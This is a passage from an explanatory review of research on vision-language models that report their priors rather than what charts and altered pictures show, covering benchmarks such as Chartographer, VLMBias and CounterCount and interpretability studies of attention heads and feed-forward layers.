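Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models seem to offer a good test of the effect of size because, on average, they know the facts equally well. Without a chart, the versions with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters gave the factual answer on 62.7%, 62.8% and 62.9% of trials. The smallest has an index near zero, while the two larger ones clearly lean towards the facts. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the models differ in how much weight they give to the same knowledge.

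The contrast is less striking in the plain percentages. All three models chose the factual answer more often than the chart's, even the smallest, by 47% to 33%. The smallest model's index is near zero because it read only 46% of the anonymised charts correctly, so its baseline for chart answers was already low. The 32-billion-parameter version read 73% of them correctly but gave the chart's answer in only 38% of conflict trials, a much larger drop.

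The larger model may disregard more of what it can read, or the smaller one may have made some lucky guesses, which count for more when the calculation divides them by a low reading score. The intervals for the two models overlap slightly, so the data don't settle which explanation is right. Size also doesn't have the same effect in other model families. Meta's larger Llama 4 model, Maverick, leans less towards the facts than the smaller Scout, and Google's two Gemma models are nearly the same.

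### Published charts with new data

For Chartographer, Jiang and colleagues altered published charts, which are closer to what people actually give to models than CVLAT's charts are. They come from ChartQA, which has mostly conventional charts from the web; CharXiv, which has figures from scientific papers; and ChartMuseum, which has more unusual designs made by people. The table shows average accuracy in percent for nine commercial and six open models.

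| Collection | Models | Original chart | Redrawn, same data | New data | Relative change, original to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Commercial | 92 | 92 | 89 | −3% |
| ChartQA | Open | 83 | 83 | 78 | −6% |
| CharXiv | Commercial | 59 | 65 | 62 | +4% |
| CharXiv | Open | 35 | 38 | 35 | −3% |
| ChartMuseum | Commercial | 57 | 57 | 45 | −21% |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 28 | 27 | 24 | −15% |

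The rise on CharXiv is misleading because the redrawn figures were easier to read than the published ones. Across all 15 models, accuracy on the new data was on average about 6% lower than on the redrawn figures. The fall on ChartMuseum is nearly the same with either baseline. It is statistically significant for seven of the nine commercial models, including the strongest, GPT-5.4, whose accuracy fell from 70% to 55%.

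We can partly tell how much of this is due to priors by separating stale predictions, which repeat the old answer, from noisy updates, which give a new wrong one. The table counts only charts that a model had answered correctly in their original form.

| Collection | Models | Correct on new data (%) | Stale prediction (%) | Noisy update (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Commercial | 92.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
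| ChartQA | Open | 85.1 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| CharXiv | Commercial | 72.6 | 6.0 | 21.4 |
| CharXiv | Open | 47.3 | 14.9 | 37.8 |
| ChartMuseum | Commercial | 57.9 | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 41.0 | 15.8 | 43.2 |

On ChartMuseum, commercial models lost 12 percentage points of accuracy when the data changed. They would still have lost about 7 if all their predictions that gave the old answer had been correct. Memory of the original answers can therefore directly account for at most about 5 of the 12 points, and probably fewer, because some of those predictions will be misreadings that happen to match the old answer. This limit doesn't apply to more general expectations, which can also produce wrong answers that differ from the old one.

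One of the stale cases shows how hard the causes are to separate. The chart shows the ages at which people spend time on various activities, and the question asks which "time waster" lasts longest. The answer was watching television in the original chart but something else in the new version, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all still answered television. GPT-5.4 justified both answers in almost the same words, which suggests recall. Claude gave a different starting age for television the second time, so it may have taken something from the new chart. Many people would also guess television without seeing any chart.

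Other errors can be explained without a prior. In the new version of a metal price chart, the peak moved from May 2024 to December 2024, which had no label on the axis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered November, the nearest labeled month.

The difference in accuracy between question types also suggests that models have trouble reading the charts. When commercial models had answered correctly on the original ChartMuseum chart, they were right on 79% of the new versions if the answer was in printed text, but on only 46% if it depended on the shapes and positions of the marks. Memory alone wouldn't produce this gap, because a model that had memorised the original charts could presumably recall a printed number as easily as the longest bar. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because a prior has more influence when the chart is hard to read.

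Some of the failures don't recur every time a model is rerun. Jiang and colleagues ran five GPT models two more times on ChartMuseum. In 321 cases, a model had solved the original but failed at least one new version. About two thirds of these cases (216) recurred in both extra runs.

Three models were tested on both CVLAT and Chartographer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the factual answer on 31% of trials in CVLAT, but its rate of stale predictions on ChartMuseum was 7%. The corresponding figures were 43% and 7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 47% and 9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The two measures aren't equivalent, but a gap this large probably reflects the choice of charts. Most models have strong priors about whether China has more people than South Korea, but few can have them about the details of a published figure.

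## Does the same error occur with pictures other than charts?

A model's training data contain many statements that dogs have four legs and that the Adidas logo has three stripes, but far fewer about any particular chart. If priors cause misreports, models should often misreport altered pictures of familiar things. Several research groups have tested this, mostly by asking models to count.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

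*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, a benchmark of 464 pictures, each shown at three sizes. Image generators added a leg to photorealistic animals and changed logos on cars and shoes. Code produced the flags, boards and other abstract pictures. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The table gives the accuracy of five models from the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

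| Task | What was changed | Mean accuracy (%) | Worst to best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2 | 0–10 |
| Logos | Number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6 | 2–9 |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9 | 3–15 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced at the start of a game | 26 | 9–44 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2 | 0–5 |
| Optical illusions | Half altered so that the usual answer is wrong | 51 | 49–54 |
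| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22 | 18–35 |

The average accuracy is 17%, but that includes the illusions, which have yes-or-no questions that a model could get half right by guessing. Without them it is 11%. Across the whole benchmark, 76% of all answers, including the right ones, matched the prior. Without the illusions, roughly 85% of the wrong counts were the expected number.

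Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so no model could have learned what they should contain. Even so, 56% of the wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. Here the expectation came from the rest of the picture, not from training.

In a sanity check, the models correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures. This confirms that they had the priors, but it doesn't show that they can count. Some of the tasks are also hard in themselves. People working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%.

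Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy was 100% on ordinary pictures and 25% on altered ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. However, the right answer was always "yes" for the ordinary pictures and "no" for the altered ones. A model that tends to say "yes" would produce the same result, which weakens the evidence that the models were reporting their priors.

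When Vo and colleagues removed the background around the relevant object, or redrew the abstract pictures without the familiar context, accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and the share of expected answers fell from 76% to 35%. So recognising the subject seems to trigger many of the errors. But only about half of the expected answers that disappeared were replaced by right answers. The rest were replaced by different wrong answers, which suggests that the models were also bad at counting the parts.

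Printing the subject's name on the picture, for example "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. Telling the models to double-check barely helped.

### Counts small enough for anyone

*CounterCount*, which first appeared in May 2026, uses mostly small numbers to try to keep counting skill from affecting the comparison. Each of its 554 pairs has an ordinary picture and an edited copy, such as a rabbit with four ears. Twenty-five people saw each picture for a few seconds, and the majority chose the right count for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. A typical individual would probably score somewhat lower, but the task is clearly easy.

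*CounterCount* tested 16 models, some released as late as summer 2026, with reasoning turned off. Their average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 97%, but scored only 47% on altered ones, below the open models Gemma 4 31B (65%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62%). In 77% of all errors, the model answered with the usual number. The questions had four options, but removing the options lowered average accuracy on altered pictures by less than 3 points.

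Counting skill also matters here. Accuracy on the altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on the ordinary pictures showed no such decline, presumably because a model already knows how many legs a spider has and doesn't need to count them.

Models made this error more often when parts were removed from a picture than when parts were added. When the edit removed something, such as one of a dog's legs, models gave the usual number 64 to 67% of the time, depending on how many parts were missing. When it added something, they did so 22 to 36% of the time. Whether parts were removed or added mattered more than how many. This may be because an extra ear is visible in the picture, while a missing leg leaves only a gap.

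Four experiments tried to move the models towards the picture:

| Experiment | Models | Accuracy on altered pictures (points) | Answers giving the usual number (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some pictures are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Strengthen attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

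Blurring made the subject harder to recognise while leaving its ears or legs sharp. It can't hide the subject completely, since a feathered wing still suggests a bird. The warning was that counts might be unrealistic and that models should count only what they saw. People who received the same warning scored 97.8%, almost exactly as before, because they had already been counting.

In the reasoning experiment, four open models could write up to 16,384 tokens before answering, but the gain was small. In VLMBias, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. The longer reasoning may not have caused the fall, because harder pictures may have led to longer reasoning. OpenAI's o3 wrote no reasoning for 36% of the questions.

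At each step, a language model gives every part of its input an attention weight, which determines how much that part contributes to the computation. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, it gave the counted parts 35% more weight on average than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma 3 4B, the difference was 20%. This is only a correlation, so *CounterCount* then intervened on the weights. The weights come from scores that the model exponentiates and rescales to add up to one, so adding log 3 to the score of each patch that shows an ear triples its weight relative to the unchanged parts. The intervention adds no information, so when it corrects a wrong answer, the model must already have had the information it needed.

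*CounterCount* concludes that models have the visual evidence but underuse it. The experiment shows this only for the few answers that changed. The gap between ordinary and altered pictures was 42 points, and none of the four experiments closed much more than a tenth of it. The attention result is also a best case, because it uses the best of 12 settings for each model and needs someone to mark the relevant parts beforehand. In the remaining errors, the model may have extracted evidence that these methods failed to bring out, or it may never have extracted the evidence.

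### Missing parts, wrong colours and brain scans

VLMs might be unusually bad at counting, so it helps to test other kinds of alteration. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on PriVE-Bench, which has 1,469 altered images across five domains. They stated the prior in the prompt before asking about the picture and turned reasoning off, so the scores reflect a stress test rather than ordinary use.

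| Domain | Average, ordinary (%) | Average, altered (%) | Prior-driven answers to altered pictures (%) | GPT-5, ordinary (%) | GPT-5, altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected part removed | 84 | 53 | 43 | 97 | 58 |
| Number of parts or objects | 83 | 17 | 78 | 93 | 15 |
| Fashion logos and monograms | 66 | 30 | 68 | 68 | 44 |
| Colour and other features of common objects | 86 | 54 | 46 | 73 | 85 |
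| Brain scans | 53 | 35 | 59 | 61 | 32 |

Accuracy fell in every domain on average, so the error also occurs outside counting, though counting was by far the worst. GPT-5 did better on the altered common objects than on the ordinary ones. It apparently had little trouble reporting an odd colour even when the prompt mentioned the normal one. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller, older open model, fell from 86% to 22% on the same pictures.

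The brain scans come from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which can record the same slice of a brain in several ways, each with its own pattern of light and dark. Sun and colleagues took two such recordings of a patient with a tumour and copied the tumour area from one into the other. They then ask whether the tumour area belongs to the same kind of recording as the tissue around it. A model that relies on its prior treats the whole image as one kind of recording.

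Medical scans are the least convincing of the five domains. The models were right only 53% of the time on unaltered scans, so many of the models may not have been able to do the task at all. Gemma 3 12B scored 31% on the unaltered scans and 67% on the altered ones, which looks more like a tendency to report mismatches than an ability to detect them. The task is also far from anything a radiologist does, so it gives little idea of how often a model would describe an abnormal scan as normal in a hospital.

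Sun and colleagues also showed the models the ordinary and altered pictures together and asked them to compare the two. Seven of the eight models became more accurate overall, and GPT-5 improved by 8 points. But when the altered picture lacked an expected part, seven of the eight became less accurate. The ordinary picture may have reinforced the idea that the part should be there. Crops and enlarged views of the altered area had mixed effects.

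### The same passage as text and as a picture

One explanation for all these results is that models give more weight to text than to images. If so, what they learned from text would override what a picture shows. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) tested this idea by keeping the content the same and changing only its form.

They first asked 13 models factual questions with no evidence and kept a question only if the model gave the same answer five times in a row. Then they supplied a passage that contradicted this answer, either as ordinary text or as an image of the same text. A model counted as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer three times out of three. The comparison between the two forms is a normalised gap:

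$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{followed as image} - \text{followed as text}}{\text{followed as image} + \text{followed as text}} \times 100$$

A positive gap means that the model followed the passage over its own memory more often when the passage was shown as an image. Nine of the 13 models had a positive gap on each of two question sets, but for most models the format made little difference. On the first set, which used passages written by language models, 11 of the 13 gaps were smaller than 10. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a gap of 43. A model would get that gap if it followed 50% of the passages as images and 20% as text, but also if it followed 5% and 2%, so the gap alone doesn't show how often the model changed its answer. GPT-4o followed the passages more often as images on one question set and more often as text on the other. The two LLaVA models, which are older, followed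 them more often as text on both.

Whether a passage was text or an image mattered much more when a model received one of each at once and the two contradicted both its memory and each other. Eight of the 13 models switched their preference when the order changed on the first question set, and six did on the second, mostly favouring whichever passage came last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image in either order, and the LLaVA models favoured the text.

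The form of the evidence can change whether models answer from the evidence or from their priors, but not in a consistent direction. When an image states the contradicting answer in words, most models follow it about as readily as they follow text. This suggests that models don't fall back on their priors simply because the evidence is a picture. With the picture of the five-legged dog, a model must also find the answer itself, because no words in the picture state it. However, Lee, Yoon and Kim tested no photographs or charts, so this explanation remains an inference from separate experiments.

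Highlighting the words in the image that contained the answer shifted models' preferences between text and images considerably, but changing the colour of the whole text or background had little effect. When Qwen2.5-VL received images cut up the way LLaVA cuts them, its gap went from +10 to −37, close to LLaVA's. Part of the apparent preference for text or images may therefore come from how the software prepares the image.

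### What differs from charts

In a chart, the prior is evoked mostly by the labels, which a tester can replace, but a photograph of a parrot has no label to remove. When *CounterCount* replaced "parrot" with "animal" in its questions, accuracy hardly changed, because the models could still recognise the bird. This also explains why printing a name on the pictures in VLMBias had only a modest effect. Blurring a picture or removing its background is the closest equivalent to anonymising a chart, but it changes the visual evidence as well as the model's expectations.

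It is harder with these pictures than with charts to tell whether a model has reported its prior or misread the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro could read most of bluffbench's neutral plots, so misreading explains little of its failure on the altered famous datasets. On VLMBias, it scored only 41% even with the backgrounds removed, so poor counting may explain many of its errors.

The small size of the parts is probably the main reason. A reversed slope involves every point in the plot, so it stays visible even if the model misreads a few points. An extra leg may take up only a thin strip of the image, and the model gets the answer wrong if it misses that leg or counts another one twice. The models in VLMBias did worse on birds' thin legs than on mammals' legs, and worse on car logos, which are often tiny, than on shoe logos. When the evidence is this weak, even a moderate prior can decide the answer.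 The closest match among charts is bluffbench2, which has subtle flaws, rather than the mtcars plot.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, gave the expected answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones. In *CounterCount*, larger models generally did better, except in the Gemma 3 family. Results for charts were similarly mixed.

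### Are these findings already out of date?

Findings about language models often go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They count a finding as expired if the newest models show at most a fifth of the original effect. Of the 50 findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. The expired findings included failures to count letters and to find facts in the middle of long texts.

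The findings that Queen and Zou name in their summary all concern text. Their result is a reason to doubt old scores in general, but it doesn't show whether the scores from the studies of altered pictures still hold. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, adds that academic publishing is often too slow for general claims about models, and gives the example of a 2026 paper based on GPT-4o. PriVE-Bench has a milder form of this problem, since its two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were about a year old when it appeared.

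*CounterCount* offers a rough substitute for a retest. In VLMBias, accuracy fell by 83 points between ordinary and altered pictures, so by Queen and Zou's rule the effect would expire once that drop shrank to about 17 points. The models in *CounterCount* fell by 42 points on average, and Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-2026 model released about a year after VLMBias, fell by 49. The pictures are different and mostly easier to count, so the effect may have shrunk less than these numbers suggest. Still, Sonnet 5's drop is well above 17 points, so the effect has not expired, at least with reasoning turned off. It is not yet known how the leading models do on the same pictures when they can reason at length.

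## What inside the model lets the prior win?

Test scores show how often a model reports its prior, but not which part of the computation produces the wrong word. To investigate this, researchers read the model's intermediate numbers, change some of them and check whether the answer changes. Outsiders can't do this with Claude or GPT-5, so the experiments below use open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of these models are small.

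### One answer, step by step

In the altered diamonds data, heavier stones cost less. After plotting price against carat (a unit of weight), a model might write "The plot shows a strong". Its prior then favours "positive" as the next word, although the plot supports "negative".

Each vector in the language model's input, whether it comes from a word or from the plot, has its own position. The model updates all of these vectors in a series of layers, each with two steps. A model with 7 billion parameters has around 30 layers.

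In the attention step, each position collects information from other positions. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, often 16 to 32. At the last position, which produces the next word, one head may copy mostly from the image vectors while another copies from the words "carat" and "price".

The feed-forward layers process each position separately. Research on text models suggests that they store many of the facts learned in training. If the vector at a position already combines diamonds, weight and price, a feed-forward layer can add the association that price rises with weight, without using the plot.

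Every head and feed-forward layer adds its output to the vector already at that position, which works like a running total. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score *s* for every possible next word. The difference between two scores determines how much more probable one word is than the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{positive})}{P(\text{negative})} = e^{\,s_{\text{positive}} - s_{\text{negative}}}$$

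These invented numbers show how the prior can win:

| Source | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|
| Heads that copy from the plot | −2.0 |
| Heads that copy from the names and code | +0.8 |
| Feed-forward layers | +1.7 |
| Total | +0.5 |

The plot has the largest single effect, but "positive" still ends up about 1.6 times as probable as "negative". A model that always picks the likeliest word will write "positive" every time. That word then becomes part of the input and favours a matching continuation, such as "larger diamonds cost more". (In a real model the parts don't add up so neatly, because later layers react to what earlier ones have added.)

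The word "price" may appear in the question, in the code the model has just written and on the axis of the plot, and each appearance can add support for the expected word. The image vectors can therefore contribute to the prior too, because they contain the plot's labels as well as its points.

### How chart information reaches the answer

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, traced how two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters read the height of a bar. They used activation patching, which starts with two charts that differ in one respect. The researchers save some of the vectors from the run on chart A, insert them at the same positions in the run on chart B, and measure how far the answer moves towards A's:

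$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_B}{M_A - M_B}$$

Here *M* is the log-probability of chart A's answer minus that of chart B's. If *M* is +4 on chart A, −4 on chart B and +2 after patching, *R* is 0.75, so the inserted vectors carry most of the information that separates the two answers.

In one test, the charts differed in which colour the legend gave each data series. Patching the legend's positions worked in the early layers, but the effect gradually faded. Patching the series name in the question worked in the middle layers, and the last position mattered more in later layers. Niu and colleagues then restored the legend early on and reset the series name in a deeper layer. This lowered *R* from 0.97 to 0.54 in one model and from 0.91 to 0.70 in the other, while resetting other words or the bars had little or no effect.

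So information from the chart can pass through the position of a word in the question before it reaches the answer. The position of "price" might carry both evidence from the plot and an association from training. Niu and colleagues didn't test this, because their labels were meaningless words and they kept only charts that both models read correctly.

Some chart information doesn't reach the language model in a usable form. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant et al., 2025) tested three open models on simple scatter plots with 1 to 16 points. The models had to count the points, give their coordinates or work out distances and averages. Average accuracy ranged from 55% to 69%, and no model ever counted 16 points correctly.

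Tartaglini and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover facts from the models' internal vectors. The probes recovered the points' positions with 100% accuracy from the image encoder, but less accurately from the language model. The researchers conclude that the problem arises as information passes from the encoder to the language model. When they supplied the correct coordinates as text, two of the models improved substantially. The third, InternVL3, changed little, probably because it could already list coordinates well.

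The probes don't prove that the information is lost at the handoff, because a linear probe can recover only information stored in a simple form. The language model may still hold the positions in a more complicated form. And a successful probe doesn't show that the model can use the information the probe found.

Giving the models the correct coordinates made them worse at judging whether the correlation in a plot of 16 to 128 points was above or below 0.5. It also made them worse at finding clusters and outliers. Training on up to 100,000 examples raised average accuracy from 54–67% to 78–86%, so lack of practice doesn't explain all of the errors.

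These plots showed coloured shapes with no real subject, so the models had no prior to report. A poor handoff could still make a model more likely to report its prior by weakening the evidence against it. This seems to explain missed small flaws better than it explains misreported slopes, since the models in bluffbench read most neutral plots correctly.

### Copying a false claim from the question

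Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied how words in a question can override a picture. They showed three models with about 7 billion parameters pictures of objects that the models had counted correctly when asked directly. They then asked the models to describe the wrong number of objects, such as four waterlilies in a picture of three. With two to four objects, the models accepted the false number about 20 to 40% of the time. With more objects, this rose to 80 or 90%, and one model described 59 cats in a picture of nine.

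To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average, which removes whatever the head had copied from the input. Disabling three heads in one model and ten in each of the others reduced acceptance of the false number from 43–64% to 1–10% and raised correct counts from 31–46% to 71–78%. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. The same heads also made models repeat false colours, so they aren't specific to numbers.

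The most influential heads were in the first layer. Two of the models have different image encoders but are built on the same language model, and the same two heads ranked highest in both. The copying therefore probably originates in the language model.

A question about diamonds normally doesn't state the trend, so these heads can't supply the expected word by themselves. They could help once the text contains a false claim, such as a comment the model wrote in its code. But copying doesn't explain bluffbench's experiment with a second model, where the main model reported its prior even though the text contained the correct description. There, stored associations must have outweighed the text as well.

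### Heads that favour the picture and heads that favour the fact

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that settle conflicts between a picture and stored knowledge. Their dataset, WHOOPS-AHA!, pairs pictures of absurd scenes with unfinished sentences. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, with the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%, and Gemma 3 12B gave it 100%. With the picture, both gave "sun" a higher probability than "moon". Across more than 430 examples per model, they gave the known fact the higher probability only about a quarter of the time.

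Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a single head's output to turn it into word scores. This shows whether the head raises the score of "moon" or "sun" more. Most heads had no consistent preference. The researchers selected the 20 that most often favoured the fact and the 20 that most often favoured the picture, out of 1,024 heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 768 in Gemma. In LLaVA-NeXT, about 60% of the picture heads' attention went to the image, compared with under 30% for the fact heads.

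Then they changed the attention weights at the last position. When they strengthened the fact heads' attention to the text and weakened the picture heads' attention to the image, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the fact 74% of the time, up from 27%. The same change raised Gemma's rate to 83%, from either 24% or 18% (the paper gives both figures). The opposite change lowered LLaVA-NeXT's rate to 16%. Intervening on 100 random heads instead had little effect. Weakening the picture heads did not change the models' accuracy on ordinary questions about which objects a photo shows, so these heads seem to matter mainly when the picture and the fact conflict.

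"Moon" isn't clearly a mistake here, because the sentence isn't a request to describe the picture. The change towards the picture is more relevant to faithful reports, and it was much smaller than the change towards the fact. LLaVA-NeXT still preferred the fact in 16% of cases, so these 40 heads don't account for every answer based on the prior.

### Does the picture win by default?

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* that a model gives the visual answer by default, and that the prior wins only when a few heads add it. They showed five models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?"

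The models answered at least 86% of the "here" questions correctly. They got 18 to 56% of the "usually" questions right, because they often named the colour in the picture. So with these pictures, the models mistakenly reported the evidence instead of the prior far more often than the reverse.

Lietzow and colleagues patched the output of individual heads from one question's run into the other's to find which heads accounted for the difference between the two runs. They then zeroed the output of the most important heads at the last position and counted how many answers switched to the competing colour. The last two columns of the table come from a second version of the test.

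| Model | Heads removed in main test | "Usually" answers switched (%) | "Here" answers switched (%) | Second test: "usually" (%) | Second test: "here" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 85 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68 | 2 | 0.5 | 9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 96 | 1 | 36 | 17 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 89 | 2 | 26 | 2 |

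In the main test, removing fewer than 4% of the heads changed most "red" answers to the "usually" question to "blue", but hardly changed the answers to the "here" question. (The paper's figure of 2.5 to 4.8% also includes heads with the opposite effect.) Some of the later heads directly raised the score of a colour word, while earlier heads changed what information reached the last position. When the question asked what was usual, the earlier heads in the Qwen and LLaVA models shifted about a fifth of their attention from the image to the text. In PaliGemma, the earlier heads kept attending to the image but extracted different information from it.

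Removing feed-forward layers had a weaker effect than removing the heads in most models, so Lietzow and colleagues describe these layers as amplifying the prior. But in the smallest Qwen model, removing them switched 74% of the "usually" answers, nearly as many as removing the heads. Repeating the experiment with other absurd scenes gave the same pattern with smaller differences, though there were only 17 to 33 usable examples per model.

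The main weakness is that the two conditions used different questions, so the heads may respond to the word "usually" rather than to a conflict between picture and knowledge. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge this, and in a second test they kept the question the same and changed the picture. They stress that removing the heads found this way switched at most 41% of the "here" answers, well below the 68 to 96% of "usually" answers switched in the main test. But within the second test, three of the five models lost more "here" answers than "usually" answers. The visual answer therefore depends on particular heads too, and calling it the "default" may be too strong.

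The analysis also covers only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 of the 467. This leaves out every case where a model answered "red" when asked about the strawberry in the picture, which is the error at issue. The same heads may add the prior when nobody has asked for it, but the experiment doesn't show this.

### When a blue banana is "yellow"

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) examined such errors in ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. It compared pictures for which a model favoured the colour shown, such as blue for a blue banana, with pictures for which the model favoured the object's usual colour. Linear probes recovered the colour shown about equally well in both groups. This supports the idea that a model can detect the evidence and still report its prior, although a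 probe can find information the model doesn't use.

Their other evidence is weaker. They report that the gap between the two words' final scores predicts which models succeed, while the strength of the image information doesn't. But a model succeeds precisely when the visual word has the higher final score, so the first correlation is close to true by definition. They also inserted vectors from a picture of a yellow banana into the run with the blue one, which changed 60 to 84% of answers from the colour shown to the usual one. This shows that colour information passes through those layers, but not what makes "yellow" win when the information still indicates blue, because the patch replaced the evidence itself.

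The researchers then tried to correct the errors by adding the average difference between recoloured and ordinary pictures, or selected parts of it, to the early layers. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the better method for each raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points, removing roughly 15 to 30% of the errors. *CounterCount* found a similarly small gain from strengthening attention. Increasing model size helped more in two of the three model families. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 favoured the colour shown on 58% of pictures, and the 26-billion-parameter version did so on 87%. Qwen2-VL rose from 75% to 96% with size, while LLaVA-1.5 stayed at 91%.

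### Damping the feed-forward layers

In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace wrong answers to the feed-forward layers. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photo, and measured how much each layer raised the right answer's score relative to the wrong one's. Attention favoured the right answer on average, whether or not the model gave it. The feed-forward steps in layers 16 to 22 shifted the relative score by 8.4 towards the right answer when the model was correct, and by 3.5 towards the wrong answer when it wasn't.

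Guo and colleagues conclude that these layers are the source of the priors, but only 10 of the 50 answers were wrong, and they didn't check whether those answers matched what the model would have said without the photo. In the other 40, the same layers strongly supported the right answer, while the remaining feed-forward layers together worked against it by 6.7, so feed-forward layers don't simply add errors that attention has to overcome.

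Their remedy, which gives the paper its name, reduces the output of a chosen feed-forward layer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (1 - \alpha)\,F(h)$$

Here *h* is the vector after the attention step, *F*(*h*) is what the feed-forward layer normally adds, and *α* is the strength of the damping. With *α* = 0.6, the layer adds only 40% of its usual output. In the invented diamonds example, suppose one layer supplies 1.0 of the 1.7 that favours "positive". Damping reduces this to 0.4, so the total falls from +0.5 to −0.1 and "negative" scores slightly higher than "positive".

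The method needs no training and made answers only about 3% slower. The table shows how often models invented objects when describing photos.

| Model | Captions with invented objects, before (%) | After damping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | 63.4 | 49.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B | 57.8 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.8 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 29.2 | 31.0 |

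Only InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, improved a lot. LLaVA-1.5 also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects actually in the photos. On the hardest yes-or-no questions, accuracy changed by less than one point for the three older models. The best setting also depends on the task. Captions worked best with one layer's feed-forward output removed completely, while a broader test of perception needed *α* = 0.02, which changes almost nothing.

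Inventing an object is also a different error from reversing a trend. Guo and colleagues didn't test pictures altered to contradict a known fact, so *FADE* offers little evidence that damping would correct a misreport caused by the model's prior.

### How well do these accounts fit together?

The papers' findings about attention conflict less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues add up all the heads in a layer and find that attention favours the right answer. Ortu and colleagues also find that attention as a whole favours the picture, while feed-forward layers favour stored facts, but they identify individual heads that favour stored facts too. A few heads can therefore favour the prior even when the total favours the picture. Lietzow and colleagues' results would also fit if those heads pass on the cue that a feed-forward layer needs to add the association, but no one has tested that whole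 chain.

Results on patching conflict more sharply. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed almost no answers when they patched only the last position, whereas Lietzow and colleagues changed many. Layer depth is a likely reason, since Niu and colleagues found that information from the legend reaches the last position mainly in later layers. Also, one experiment transferred a different picture, while the other transferred a different question.

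Whether models by default report what a picture shows, rather than their prior, probably depends on how strong the visual evidence is. A blue strawberry's colour covers a large area, and most models report it. The extra legs in VLMBias were much smaller details, and models rarely reported them.

These conflicts all involve colours, objects or numbers, and the researchers mostly scored a single word or a short answer. The two chart studies used plots without a competing prior. No published experiment seems to have traced why a model describes a chart's trend wrongly in free text, and the frontier models that made the mtcars error are closed.

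But researchers could test this directly on Gemma 4 26B, an open model that still failed on most of bluffbench's altered famous datasets. They could give it the altered diamonds plot once with the real names and once with `x` and `y`, then look for the heads and layers that turn "negative" into "positive".

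## When is it right to trust the prior over the picture?

A model can be right to let its prior outweigh a picture, just as anyone with imperfect eyesight should weigh what they see against what they already know. A driver who thinks a distant sign says "speed limit 800" is right to conclude that it says 80.

### The case for the prior

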